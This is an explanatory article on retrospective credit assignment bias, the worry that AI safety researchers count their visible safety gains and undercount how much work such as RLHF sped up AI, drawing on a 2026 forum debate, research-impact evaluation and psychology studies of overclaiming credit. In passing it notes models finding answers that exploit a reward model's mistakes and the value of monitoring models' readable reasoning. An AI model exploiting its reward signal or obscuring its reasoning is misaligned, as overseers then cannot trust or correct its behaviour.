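# Retrospective credit assignment bias: how researchers judge whether their AI safety work helped

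## What is the bias, and who says it exists?

Retrospective credit assignment bias is the tendency, when judging past work, to count effects that are easy to see and trace and to undercount effects spread thinly over many people, firms or years. The phrase is descriptive, and psychologists have not established an effect by that name. The bias has become a concern in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because a project there can make AI systems safer while also making them more useful, which draws in money and talent and brings more powerful systems sooner. Researchers who see the safety gain much more clearly than the speedup will tend to conclude that their work helped, whether or not it did.

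The claim that safety researchers are prone to this bias appears in an exchange of August 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field argues in public. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, had posted *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). It is a history of how researchers who said they were working on safety did much to advance the abilities of AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. One of the longest replies came from Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to check unaided.)

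Marks set out the argument he thought most likely to make him change career: he follows much the same policy as Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who shaped OpenAI's early safety work; they made things worse; therefore he should stop. He accepted that he follows their policy and that a bad record would be a reason to stop. That left the question of whether their work had made things worse, and he asked Ngo for a more careful account of its benefits. Ngo answered that this would mean comparing the real past with imagined alternatives, which he did not think anyone could do reliably.

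Marks named the bias a little later. Ngo had compared safety researchers at AI companies to people who worked on weapons before the First World War in the hope of making the war less severe. Marks replied that the comparison applies mainly to people who want to do good by helping a favoured company win. He agreed that several distortions make that strategy look better than it is, and added another in parentheses: "it's easier to observe impact from doing stuff than from not doing stuff". He wrote that retrospective assessments therefore favour action, especially action that leads to more power and so more ability to act.

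Marks did not explain why power should matter so much. Presumably, a researcher who gains a large team and computing budget runs more projects and can point to the results of each, while someone who turned down the same job has no such results to show.

His remark carries some weight as an admission, since he works at one of the companies under criticism and says he would have made many of Christiano's choices himself. But it is a single sentence, without an example, about a strategy that he says is not mainly his own. It also compares acting with abstaining. Another participant in the same thread made the broader claim about the effects of a single project, writing that well-meaning people whose work advances both safety and capabilities easily overvalue the safety part and undervalue the rest.

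### Alignment, capabilities and acceleration

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research is meant to make them better at tasks such as writing programs or solving mathematical problems. The two overlap. Marks thinks progress in alignment will almost inevitably speed up the sale of AI products, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, and fixing that is alignment research that also improves the product.

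Acceleration means making powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. People who consider this harmful argue that nobody yet knows how to control systems far more capable than humans, and that earlier arrival leaves less time to find out. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay that uses RLHF (the training method described below) as one of its examples, adds that taking a small step slightly early can have large effects later, because progress in a young line of research speeds up further progress.

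Others doubt that acceleration is a harm on balance. Their main argument concerns overhang, meaning unused potential, such as idle hardware, that could later cause a sudden jump in AI ability. One commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* granted that acceleration leaves less time for alignment research, but argued that the benefit of a smaller overhang must be weighed against this. A defender of this view in the August thread argued that if AI reaches a given level of ability earlier, the world has less computing power at that point, so reaching the next level takes longer. Researchers and governments would then have more months with nearly dangerous systems, when they can learn most. Other people want what advanced AI might bring, such as cures for cancer, and will accept some risk to have it soon. Ngo himself is not confident that acceleration has been bad for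 the world. He objects that people brought about what they said they wanted to avoid, and rationalised it.

This disagreement is about whether speeding up AI is good or bad, whereas the bias concerns how much a project sped it up. Someone who thinks earlier AI is better will give a project too little credit if they overlook how much it sped AI up. The worry that researchers flatter their own work applies only where they see speeding up AI as harmful, as many in AI safety do.

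### RLHF and ChatGPT

The case on which most of this argument turns is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a method of training a model towards outputs that people prefer. A language model fresh from its first training has learned to continue text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. RLHF makes such a model behave like an assistant. OpenAI used the now standard recipe for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model tuned to follow instructions. It has three steps:

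1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a sample of requests, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This step alone is supervised fine-tuning.
2. **A reward model.** The tuned model produces several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score, r. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
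3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the demonstration step, since otherwise it tends to find odd answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, says the method works pretty well for current models and will probably fail for models that surpass their human judges. Marks knows these weaknesses well, having co-authored Casper, Davies and colleagues' *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Christiano and others who developed the method for language models saw it as a first step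 towards better forms of oversight.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model tuned for dialogue using RLHF, as a free research preview that anyone could use on a web page. GPT-3 had existed since 2020, but its users were mostly programmers. Ngo writes that ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, and took ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. He also writes that ChatGPT grew faster than any previous product and brought many billions of dollars into the field.

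Opinion on RLHF had split by November 2022. That month, the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student group, asked for reading suggestions in *Recommend HAIST resources for assessing the value of RLHF-related alignment research*. The post divided people into RLHF "optimists" and "pessimists" according to whether they thought such research did more good than harm. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his own role in RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he judged that the early work had significant value. One commenter on the essay attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

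### The claim stated exactly

Suppose a project produces a safety gain S and an acceleration harm A, each measured against what would have happened without the project, and assume for the sake of argument that both can be put in one unit. The true net effect is S − A. A person looking back detects only a share s of the gain and a share a of the harm, so their estimate is sS − aA. The claimed bias is that s is usually larger than a.

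In an invented example, an assessor detects 90% of a project's safety gain but only 30% of its harm. A project with a gain of 10 and a harm of 12 has a net effect of −2, but the assessor estimates it at 9 − 3.6, or +5.4. With these shares, every project whose harm is between one and three times its gain is harmful but looks helpful. Outside that range, the assessor correctly judges whether the project helped or harmed, but usually gets the size of the effect wrong. Even a strong bias would therefore show only that a favourable verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, not that any given project did harm. How much weaker depends on the shares of gain and harm that assessors detect, which nobody has measured.

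Researchers can also overlook a conspicuous effect when they judge their work. Everyone in the field noticed ChatGPT, but it is hard to tell how much of the boom that followed was due to a particular group of researchers and a particular method, because executives, investors, chip makers and rival laboratories also contributed. Effects other than acceleration can be overlooked in the same way. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, by someone who works in the field, warns that technical safety work may affect political polarisation, the concentration of power or the risk of conflict between great powers, and that these effects could outweigh the direct ones.

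### Three sources of error

A mistaken "it helped" can arise in three ways, which the participants in the thread often run together.

Unequal visibility is a fault in the evidence, so it would mislead even an honest outsider with nothing at stake. A safety technique leaves a paper and a measured improvement, while speeding up AI by a few weeks leaves no record linking it to the researcher. The error need not always favour the researchers, because some safety benefits are diffuse too. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* argues that critics who blame safety advocates for speeding up AI forget to ask whether the leading companies would have cared about safety at all without them. A shift in what companies care about is no easier to trace than a shift in investment.

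Self-serving judgment is a fault in the person. People have reasons to want their work to have been good, including pay, standing, friendships and the years they spent on it. The participant who described dual-effect work attributed the misjudgment to the difficulty of avoiding motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. On this account, researchers would overrate their work even if both effects were equally easy to see, and would rate it more favorably than informed outsiders do. A bad result alone is not enough to show this motive. Ngo calls the habit of producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", but *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary mistakes explain most of what he calls by that name.

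Uneven use of counterfactuals is a fault in the argument. A counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, and counterfactual impact is the difference between that and what did happen. The Australian Treasury's *Impact evaluation*, a guide for people who assess government programmes, uses a headache pill to show why this difference is hard to measure. The people who take the pill may be the ones with the worst headaches, so simply comparing them with everyone else misleads. The evaluator needs a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the pill. The history of AI has no such group, so assessors have to imagine what would have happened, and they can imagine it differently for good effects and bad ones. One participant in the thread called this a kind of accounting fraud, in which people treat the good effects of their actions as counterfactual and the bad effects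 as bound to happen anyway. For example, a researcher might say "without us this safety method would not exist" but also say, of the same method, "someone else would have built the chatbot".

That participant's opponent rightly replied that counterfactual accounting applies to both sides. A critic who blames RLHF researchers for the whole boom after ChatGPT, but dismisses their safety gains because others would soon have achieved them, makes the same mistake in reverse. Readers can check the text for this error without knowing anything about the writer, which they can't do for a hidden motive.

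Two better-known biases also distort judgments of the past. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was foreseeable all along. An example is thinking that anyone could have predicted a commercial race over chatbots in 2017, when Christiano and his colleagues published their first RLHF experiments. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even though luck can make a sensible bet fail or a reckless one succeed. Retrospective credit assignment bias distorts an earlier step, the estimate of what the work caused, so someone free of the other two biases could still get that estimate wrong.

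### The evidence so far

The case for the bias rests on argument and on what people in the field say they have noticed in themselves and their colleagues. Marks cited no measurements, and neither did the participant who wrote about dual-effect work or Jan Kulveit, a researcher in Prague who made the related complaint that people get almost no credit for steps not taken. The nearest thing to data in the thread was *Safetywashing*, a paper raised by one of its co-authors. *Safetywashing* tested whether scores on safety benchmarks rise along with general ability. About half of the safety benchmarks it tested did so strongly, including measures of how well a model matches human preferences, which RLHF trains for. This supports the premise that safety and capability are hard to separate. It does not show that safety research hastened AI, since a correlation between scores cannot establish which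 work caused which advance, and it does not measure how researchers judge their own work. Another participant thanked Ngo for a first attempt at an accounting and hoped that someone would now try it with "numbers instead of just vibes".

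## Why are safety gains easier to see than acceleration?

Suppose a team finds a way to make a language model admit when it does not know an answer. The team can train the same model with and without the new method and count how often each version makes something up. The difference is the safety gain, and the paper that reports it lists the method, date and authors. Now suppose the method also makes the model easier to sell, so the company hires more engineers and a rival releases its own product sooner. To measure that speedup, an assessor would need to know how the AI industry would have developed without the paper, which nobody can observe. Even an assessor with no stake in the answer might therefore never find the speedup, though they could find the safety gain in an afternoon.

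The missing comparison matters more because a speedup is usually small relative to the uncertainty about when things would have happened anyway. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls that in 2019 Jan Leike expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) in about six years. Almost nobody else at DeepMind expected it so soon, and by Ngo's account it has still not arrived. If the people who foresaw fast progress can be wrong by a year or more, researchers can't tell whether one project moved a date by three weeks by comparing forecasts with events.

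Acceleration also comes later than the safety gain, which a team measures before it publishes. The speedup comes only when other people read the paper, build on it and attract money, and by then many others have contributed to it. An investor who backs an AI company after trying a chatbot has reacted to the model, the web page, the price of computing and other investors' excitement, and could not say how much a training method influenced the decision.

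Companies also keep many of the relevant records private, so an outsider might have missed the connection between WebGPT and ChatGPT. Ngo's evidence that ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT is partly his own understanding from his time at OpenAI and partly a remark by a researcher on the team, who called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web".

Secrecy can hide safety gains as well. Marks said he publishes less of his work than he used to. Some of it is routine, some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, and some makes the models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who do not want to help competitors. Researchers who do explain their reasoning in public may get more than their share of both credit and blame. Ngo thanks Christiano for writing down his reasoning in enough detail for others to trace what went wrong, and warns that many other people influenced events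 in ways that are harder to follow.

### An example with numbers

The shares s and a assume that all safety gains are equally likely to be detected, and that all harms are too, though at a different rate. In practice, the chance of detecting an effect depends on how easy it is to trace, whether it is good or bad. Suppose a project has one visible benefit worth 10 units, and an assessor finds 90% of it. The project also speeds up AI through six channels, such as attracting investment, drawing students into the field and giving rivals a method to copy. Each channel does 2 units of harm, of which the assessor finds 25%. The assessor therefore records 9 units of benefit and 3 of harm, a net effect of +6, when the true effect is 10 − 12, or −2.

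The benefit is five times as large as any single harm, so an assessor who looks at the effects one at a time will conclude that the project clearly helped, even though the harms together outweigh the benefit.

Now suppose the project also has 8 units of diffuse benefit, which the assessor again finds at a rate of 25%:

| | True effect | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit | +10 | +9 |
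| Six diffuse harms | −12 | −3 |
| **Net effect so far** | **−2** | **+6** |
| Diffuse benefit | +8 | +2 |
| **Net effect with diffuse benefit** | **+6** | **+8** |

The first verdict is wrong by 8 units and has the wrong sign. The second is wrong by only 2, even though the assessor overlooks more, because the overlooked benefits offset most of the overlooked harms. If the diffuse benefit were 20 units instead of 8, the true effect would be +18 but the recorded effect would be only +11, so the project would look worse than it was.

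Undercounting diffuse effects therefore inflates a project's apparent value most when those effects are harmful on balance. Critics who say that researchers overrate their work need to show that the effects are harmful on balance, because the difficulty of seeing acceleration does not establish this.

Effects that are hard to see bias an estimate when assessors count them as zero because nobody can demonstrate them. This is an easy mistake to make, because a list of findings leaves out whatever its author failed to find. An assessor who instead guessed the size of all six harms would guess too high for some and too low for others, and the errors might roughly cancel. The opposite of counting a harm as zero is to choose whatever figure suits the argument, which is also a mistake, and critics can make it as easily as defenders.

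### Benefits that leave little trace

Diffuse benefits are easy to overlook for the same reasons. For example, nobody investigates an accident that a safety measure prevented.

Marks made a case for benefits of this kind. He complained that people often talk as if AI safety were in the worst possible state, and he described some ways in which today's systems could have been worse:

- **They could do more damage.** Marks thinks current models are capable of causing a great deal of havoc and mostly refrain, with some help from safeguards. He grants that they sometimes cause a moderate amount.
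- **Their reasoning could be unreadable.** Current models write out something close to their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor.
- **They could be useless for work that is hard to score.** A model might have been superb at making money, where success is a number, but no help in investigating why another model misbehaved.

Ngo agreed that many things have gone much better than expected, but he attributed most of them to luck and warned against inferring that the strategy was good. Marks accepted that luck and useful safety work need to be distinguished. He suspects that all three advantages owe much to companies building AI out of language models.

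Some safety researchers argued for language models as the safer route to advanced AI, so they may deserve part of the credit for readable reasoning. However, Ngo thinks the lack of good language models was a crucial bottleneck in AI progress. If so, the same researchers also helped remove that bottleneck, and an assessor who credits them with the benefit has to count the acceleration too.

Changes in what people feel free to say are another diffuse benefit. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company advised researchers not to engage with questions about extinction from AI, and to call such talk science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal lobbying, and the commenter said it helped when people such as Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher from OpenAI, joined. In Ngo's history, Irving appears mainly as the person who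 got DeepMind to take large language models seriously. Both accounts could be right. Here the acceleration is easier to trace than the benefit, because it led to a known model, Gopher, while the evidence for the benefit is a colleague's memory.

Effects on public awareness are even harder to assess. One commenter argued that if everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the AI companies, campaigners would have no warnings from chief executives to quote, and senators would see them as outsiders. That is plausible, but films had spread the idea of machines turning on people decades earlier, and concern might have grown anyway once AI systems became impressive.

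### Why restraint leaves no record

According to Jan Kulveit's comment on *What just happened?*, his research group in Prague, the Alignment of Complex Systems group, spent much of its first retreat in early 2023 on ways language models were falling short of what they could do. For example, models lacked a scratchpad, where they could work through a problem before answering, and a good harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in many steps. The group thought fixing these problems was an obvious way to make AI more capable, so it wrote nothing about them and went back to its theoretical work.

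This was the example behind Kulveit's complaint about the lack of credit for steps not taken. He thinks if his group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown, and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and raising money. He later added that this was mostly true of 2023 to 2025 and that the group's funding has since increased.

Ngo reports a similar case involving chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step and makes it better at many problems. As he understands it, the pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became common, but did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI.

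Ngo himself overlooked a case of restraint, even though he had worked at OpenAI and studied this history closely. His post originally contrasted Janus with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. That paper showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. A commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo withdrew the claim.

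In reply to Kulveit's complaint, one commenter pointed out that "anyone can claim to have not done stuff". A group that had an idea and kept quiet leaves the same public record as one that never had the idea. Suppose 100 groups published nothing about a technique, and five of them had thought of it. Someone who knows only that a particular group published nothing should put the chance that it held back at 5%. Another commenter raised the same difficulty about careers, observing that people who chose not to join an AI company usually look just like people who could not have got the job. An outsider can reasonably withhold credit in such cases, even though some people who deserve it will miss out.

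Restraint may also achieve less than it seems to. One commenter had helped press EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models, not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, but later doubted that this had made any difference and was unsure about doing it again. Others could find the same technique, and Google researchers described it publicly in January 2022, a year before the retreat in Prague. Another commenter guessed that having an idea once is a small part of the work of making AI more capable. Kulveit is also judging his own group when he says what it could have achieved, and he has as much reason to be generous as any researcher judging a published project.

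Even so, a researcher who holds back can look worse than one who goes ahead, even when the decision to hold back is assessed correctly. In the example, the first researcher's project scored +6 but did 2 units of net harm. If a second researcher considered the same project and dropped it, their true effect would be zero, and an assessor would correctly record zero. The second researcher would still score 6 units lower than the first, only because the assessor overrated the project that went ahead.

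### Action brings more action

A funder who compares these two researchers will probably fund further projects by the first, while the second may leave the field. If this happens often enough, the people with the longest records will be those who acted, and journalists will interview them and students will ask them for advice.

A field that hears mostly from researchers who prospered would get a distorted picture of what its projects usually achieve, even if all researchers judged their own projects accurately. One commenter argued similarly that competitive fields favour people who seek power, so the leading figures may seek it even if most researchers do not. On this view, self-deception among those at the top would not show that researchers in general deceive themselves.

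Kulveit's example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left over his concerns and warned the public about the risks of AI. In Ngo's post, Kokotajlo is one of the few clear examples of integrity. Kulveit argued that someone with even more integrity and foresight would never have joined OpenAI, and would then have struggled to get noticed. Kulveit also said that people pay attention to Ngo partly because he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo accepted that his money and prestige from OpenAI should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends.

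People who took part may later write critical histories of what they did. Ngo's is severe, though one commenter suggested that he now enjoys more respect than he did at OpenAI, so critics have incentives too. But participants are likely to write more about what they saw up close than about people who stayed away.

It is unclear how far the field favours those who joined AI companies, and the evidence here is limited to two YouTube searches and impressions from different social circles. One commenter found a great many talks and interviews when searching for Ngo, but only a couple of presentations when searching for Scott Garrabrant, a respected theorist who has never worked at an AI company. Others objected that in their circles, a job at an AI company harms a person's reputation and Garrabrant is held in high regard. Several well-known figures, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, have never worked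 at such a company either, and Garrabrant's low profile may be due to how technical his work is.

The same process makes it look especially good to build up a preferred AI company, on the theory that powerful AI is coming anyway and the people most worried about it should lead. Much of what goes well under this plan is easy to see, such as the company winning customers, publishing safety research and getting a hearing from governments. Much of the harm is harder to attribute to the plan, because it comes from rivals who release products sooner or spend more in response, and they would have done some of this anyway. The main benefit would come later, if the company uses its position well when it matters most. Until then, supporters can count every increase in the company's power as progress, so the plan will seem to work as long as the company grows.

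Marks, who works at such a company, thinks accelerating a preferred developer is "very unlikely" to be the best option for someone who wants to improve the world. He would rather see people join independent groups such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or safety teams at AI companies. He also warns that staff at AI companies may exaggerate the good their employer does. His advice carries some weight because it doesn't help Anthropic hire people to make its models more capable. However, he leads a safety team himself, so his recommendations include his own kind of job.

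The plan has a serious defence. One commenter argued that AI will be built by the people who build AI, so those people ought to care about the danger. A worried executive might also influence rivals and politicians in ways that are hard to trace, and a fair assessment would count that. But supporters cannot cite the company's growth as evidence that the plan is reducing the danger, because the company would grow in much the same way if the plan were making things worse.

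### What research evaluation has found

Assessors of academic research have met the same difficulties. Britain judges its universities through the Research Excellence Framework, which also determines how much public research money each one gets. Impact, meaning effects outside academia, counted for 20% of the result in 2014 and 25% in 2021. Universities submit case studies to show their impact, and expert reviewers judge how far each effect reached and how much it mattered.

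*Failures in impact evaluation* (Jancovich, Pitches and Stevenson, 2025) reviews the criticism of this system. Definitions of impact tend to assume that it is good, and the pressure to show results favours short-term effects that are easy to measure over slow and complicated ones. Izzi and Murray (2019) also criticise the assumption of benefit in development research, where case studies typically treat "no impact at all" as the worst possible outcome. A form with questions only about benefits would mislead even an honest author. Money is a separate temptation, and *Failures in impact evaluation* cites interviews with academics in Britain and Australia that revealed exaggerated claims of impact.

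They also examine their own project, FailSpace, which cost almost £350,000 and studied how arts organisations could learn from failure. More than a thousand professionals attended its workshops, more than two thousand downloaded its toolkit, and readers accessed the accompanying book 38,000 times. Because of these figures, the researchers' universities invited them to write an impact case study. But the project aimed to change attitudes, behaviour and policy, and download counts can't show whether it did. A safety team that counts citations of its paper has a similar problem.

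The verdict can also depend on when the assessor makes it. Jancovich and colleagues describe the history of thalidomide, a drug that relieved morning sickness in the 1950s, turned out to cause severe birth defects, and later proved useful against some cancers. An assessor could have reached a different conclusion at each stage.

This work shows that a large, well-funded assessment system can be built around benefits. Jancovich and colleagues combine a review of other people's criticism with a study of their own project, so their work does not show how often British case studies leave out a real harm. Some specialists want harms included. Reed and co-authors compared evaluation frameworks from many disciplines and define impact evaluation as assessing both the positive and negative effects of research.

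Harmful effects have acquired a name, "grimpact". Derrick, Faria and colleagues (2018), in *Towards characterising negative impact*, introduced the term and examined three extreme cases:

- **The MMR scare.** In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and co-authors published a paper suggesting a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Vaccination in the UK fell to 80%, well below the 95% needed to stop measles spreading.
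- **Cambridge Analytica.** An academic's app gathered data from an estimated 50 million Facebook profiles, and a political consultancy used the data to target voters.
- **The financial crisis of 2008.** Economists had given intellectual support to the deregulation of finance, and some had ties to financial firms that they did not disclose.

Derrick and colleagues could trace the harm to particular researchers and publications in the first two cases, but not in the third, the financial crisis. They write that the influence of economic theory was so diffuse that it is extremely hard to say when an assumption about efficient markets became a dogma that led to the crash. Fast Track Impact (2018), summarizing the research, goes further and says that grimpact makes it "almost impossible to assign any blame". That description fits the financial crisis much better than the other two cases.

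Acceleration resembles the economics case because it works through many people and firms over several years. But even when the source of a harm is known, its size may not be. Derrick and colleagues note that it is hard to tell how much of the fall in vaccination Wakefield's paper caused, let alone how far it diverted money from autism research or weakened trust in experts. Their analysis leaves out indirect effects, which matter most for acceleration.

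The comparison with AI safety has limits. Derrick and colleagues chose their cases because they were extreme, so the cases cannot show how common harmful research is. All three also involved some misconduct, which they think contributed to the harm, whereas critics of safety researchers mostly complain that sincere work had bad side effects. CREAF's *But, what if the research impacts are not always good news?* points out that research can also do harm without misconduct, because the world is often too complicated to predict, especially when nobody follows up on what happens.

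The economics case also suggests that researchers learn less from harm when they cannot trace it. Derrick and colleagues argue that because nobody blamed the economists who had helped make the crisis possible, economists got no feedback from the crisis, and this made it harder for them to recognise the faults in their theories.

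## What do experiments show about how people credit themselves?

If two people each say they did 60% of a job, at least one of them is wrong, and an outsider can tell without knowing anything about the job. Psychologists have used this arithmetic since the 1970s to study how people judge their own contributions. Their subjects were mostly spouses, students and paid volunteers, so the results apply to safety researchers only by analogy. But they show which mistakes people tend to make and whether wanting to look good explains them.

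Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution* (1979), asked 37 married couples about 20 activities such as grocery shopping and child care. Each spouse separately marked how far they or their partner were responsible for each activity, and the couples' answers tended to add up to more than 100%. Schroeder (2017), in a review titled *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, gives the average total as 103%.

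The excess is small, but spouses also overclaimed for bad things, such as starting arguments and messing up the house, and Schroeder reports that they did so just as readily as for good things. If they had mainly wanted to look good, they would not have overclaimed for the arguments. Ross and Sicoly suggested that people overclaim mainly because their own actions come to mind more easily. People are present for everything they do but only some of what their partners do. When the couples wrote down examples, they listed more of their own contributions than their partner's, and the people with the most lopsided lists tended to claim the most responsibility.

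Overclaiming therefore doesn't prove that researchers flatter their work. The project in the earlier example had a safety gain of 10 units and an acceleration harm of 12. Researchers who exaggerate their part in both by half would put the gain at 15 and the harm at 18, and would still conclude that the project did more harm than good, by 3 units instead of 2. They would wrongly conclude that it helped only if they exaggerated the gain more than the harm.

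### Overclaiming in groups

If people overclaim because they forget what others did, they should overclaim more in larger groups. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley tested this prediction in four studies in *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016).

The first study reanalyzed answers that Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) had collected for *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*. Authors of psychology articles had said what percentage of the work they did, and the claims for an article added up to 140% on average. The new analysis put the total at 205% for articles with three authors and 261% for articles with six. These higher totals depend partly on claims that the analysts estimated for first authors, so the growth with group size is more trustworthy than the totals. The second study found the same growth among MBA students, whose claims totaled over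 140% in study groups of eight or more.

However, the authors and students had not been randomly assigned to groups, so those in large groups may have differed from those in small ones. The third study therefore randomly assigned 339 visitors at a Chicago science museum to teams of three or six. Each person squeezed a handgrip with a counter as many times as possible in one minute, then estimated their share of the team's total. The estimates added up to 104% in teams of three and 114% in teams of six. Vanity is an unlikely explanation, since few people take much pride in squeezing a handgrip.

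In the last study, 1,962 members of an online panel recalled a group they had belonged to. Those who thought of a large group and rated only themselves claimed enough credit to imply a total of 236% for the whole group. But nobody could check these answers, and people may have remembered the groups in which they worked hardest.

Totals like these make the individual errors look bigger than they are. Dividing each total by the number of people gives the average claim:

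| Group | Claims added up to | Average claim | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 103% | 51.5% | 50% |
| Handgrip teams of three | 104% | 34.7% | 33.3% |
| Handgrip teams of six | 114% | 19% | 16.7% |
| Riddle teams of three | 153% | 51% | 33.3% |

In the handgrip teams of six, people overstated their share by a little over two percentage points on average. Guessing could produce an error of that size, because someone who doesn't know their share may pick a number towards the middle of the scale, which is too high when the right answer is about 17%.

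The last row of the table comes from *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, a preliminary draft by Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023). They recruited 291 people online, put them in teams of three to solve a riddle by text chat, and asked them to divide 100% of the credit among the members. People gave themselves 51% on average, while outside raters who read the chats gave them 33%. Participants could earn up to a dollar for matching the outsiders' ratings. Guesswork does not explain the gap, because a person with no idea who had done what could have given everyone a third. Forgetting what teammates had written can't fully explain it either, because participants had the chat transcript in front of them as they answered. People may have given themselves credit for thoughts they never typed, which raters could not see, but that can't justify an average of 51%, because the shares that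 members of a three-person team deserve must average a third.

Lepper and colleagues also checked whether the overclaimers were just overconfident. Participants took a science quiz and guessed their score, and those who guessed too high did not overclaim more than the rest. Another group of participants divided the credit three days later and still overclaimed.

### Managers who made no difference

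Schroeder also describes a series of word-search competitions that come closer to the question safety researchers face. Some teams had a manager, who encouraged the others and coordinated their work, while other teams had an observer, who only watched. Afterwards, participants estimated how many words their team had found and how many it would have found without them. The difference between the two numbers is each participant's estimate of their own counterfactual impact.

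In three of the experiments, managers believed that their teams would have done significantly worse without them, but teams with managers found about as many words as teams with observers. When managers could help to find words, their claims were more accurate, presumably because they could point to the words they had found. A researcher who advises a company or tries to change its culture is in much the same position as the managers who could not help to find words.

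In another experiment, managers had secret instructions to harm their team, for example by calling out words that were not in the puzzle. Their teammates noticed some harm, but less than the managers thought they had done. These managers overclaimed as much as managers who had tried to help.

Both kinds of manager overrated the effect they were trying to have. Most safety researchers are trying to make AI safer, not to speed it up, so they might overrate the safety gain for the same reason and give less thought to the speedup. That would produce the unequal shares the argument needs, even if the researchers were not vain. This is an extrapolation, though, because the managers did not have to estimate a side effect of their work. The married couples are some evidence against it, since few people mean to start a quarrel, yet the spouses still claimed responsibility for starting theirs. But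 the spouses had quarrels to remember, and a researcher has no similar memory of speeding up AI by a few weeks.

### Credit for success and blame for failure

Separate research does find that people tend to explain good events by something lasting in themselves and bad events by something else. A student who passes an exam may credit their intelligence, while one who fails may blame the questions. *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) pooled the research on this self-serving bias. According to a student thesis by Coalson, it found an average difference of 0.96 standard deviations between explanations of good and bad events across 266 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.02. Psychologists usually call an effect of this size large. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for a good event is higher than about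 83% of the ratings for bad ones.

The strength of the bias varies between settings. It is weaker in East Asian samples than in Western ones, and some pooled results show none among East Asians. It averages about 0.6 among athletes, but only 0.28 for how much personal responsibility they take for their team's successes and failures. That measure is closer to the question here, but only four studies have used it.

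People can claim too much responsibility for quarrels and also disown their failures, which may partly be because they are answering different questions. Ross and Sicoly asked spouses to divide responsibility between two people, and each person remembers their own part more easily. In studies of self-serving attribution, people explain why something happened, and they can blame bad luck, a hard exam or the economy. A safety researcher could face either question. They might claim too much if asked how much of a training method was their own work, whatever they think of its effects. If asked why a commercial race began, they can point to many other causes, all of them real. The researcher would be biased if they remembered other causes when explaining the race but forgot them when explaining the safety gain.

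Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) explains how people's wishes can shape their beliefs even when they are trying to be honest. Kunda argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they need a case that would persuade a neutral observer. But they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and don't notice that they would have looked for different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. In one of her experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the disease as serious. Men's opinions did not depend on how much caffeine they consumed.

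Kunda argues that people's wishes influence their beliefs most when the evidence is least conclusive. A team whose safety method failed a clear test will find it hard to believe that the method worked. But there is no such test for how much the method sped up AI development, so its inventors can honestly estimate two weeks and a critic six months.

People who are biased in this way usually can't tell. Schroeder told Medical Xpress (2016) that participants were surprised by how much they overclaimed: "They think their reporting is accurate." In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) surveyed students and airport travellers, who rated themselves as less prone to various biases than their classmates, fellow travellers or the average American. A researcher who says "I have thought about my incentives and corrected for them" may be right, but most people would say so either way. The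 same is true of critics, who see bias in the researchers more easily than in themselves.

### Software developers and AI tools

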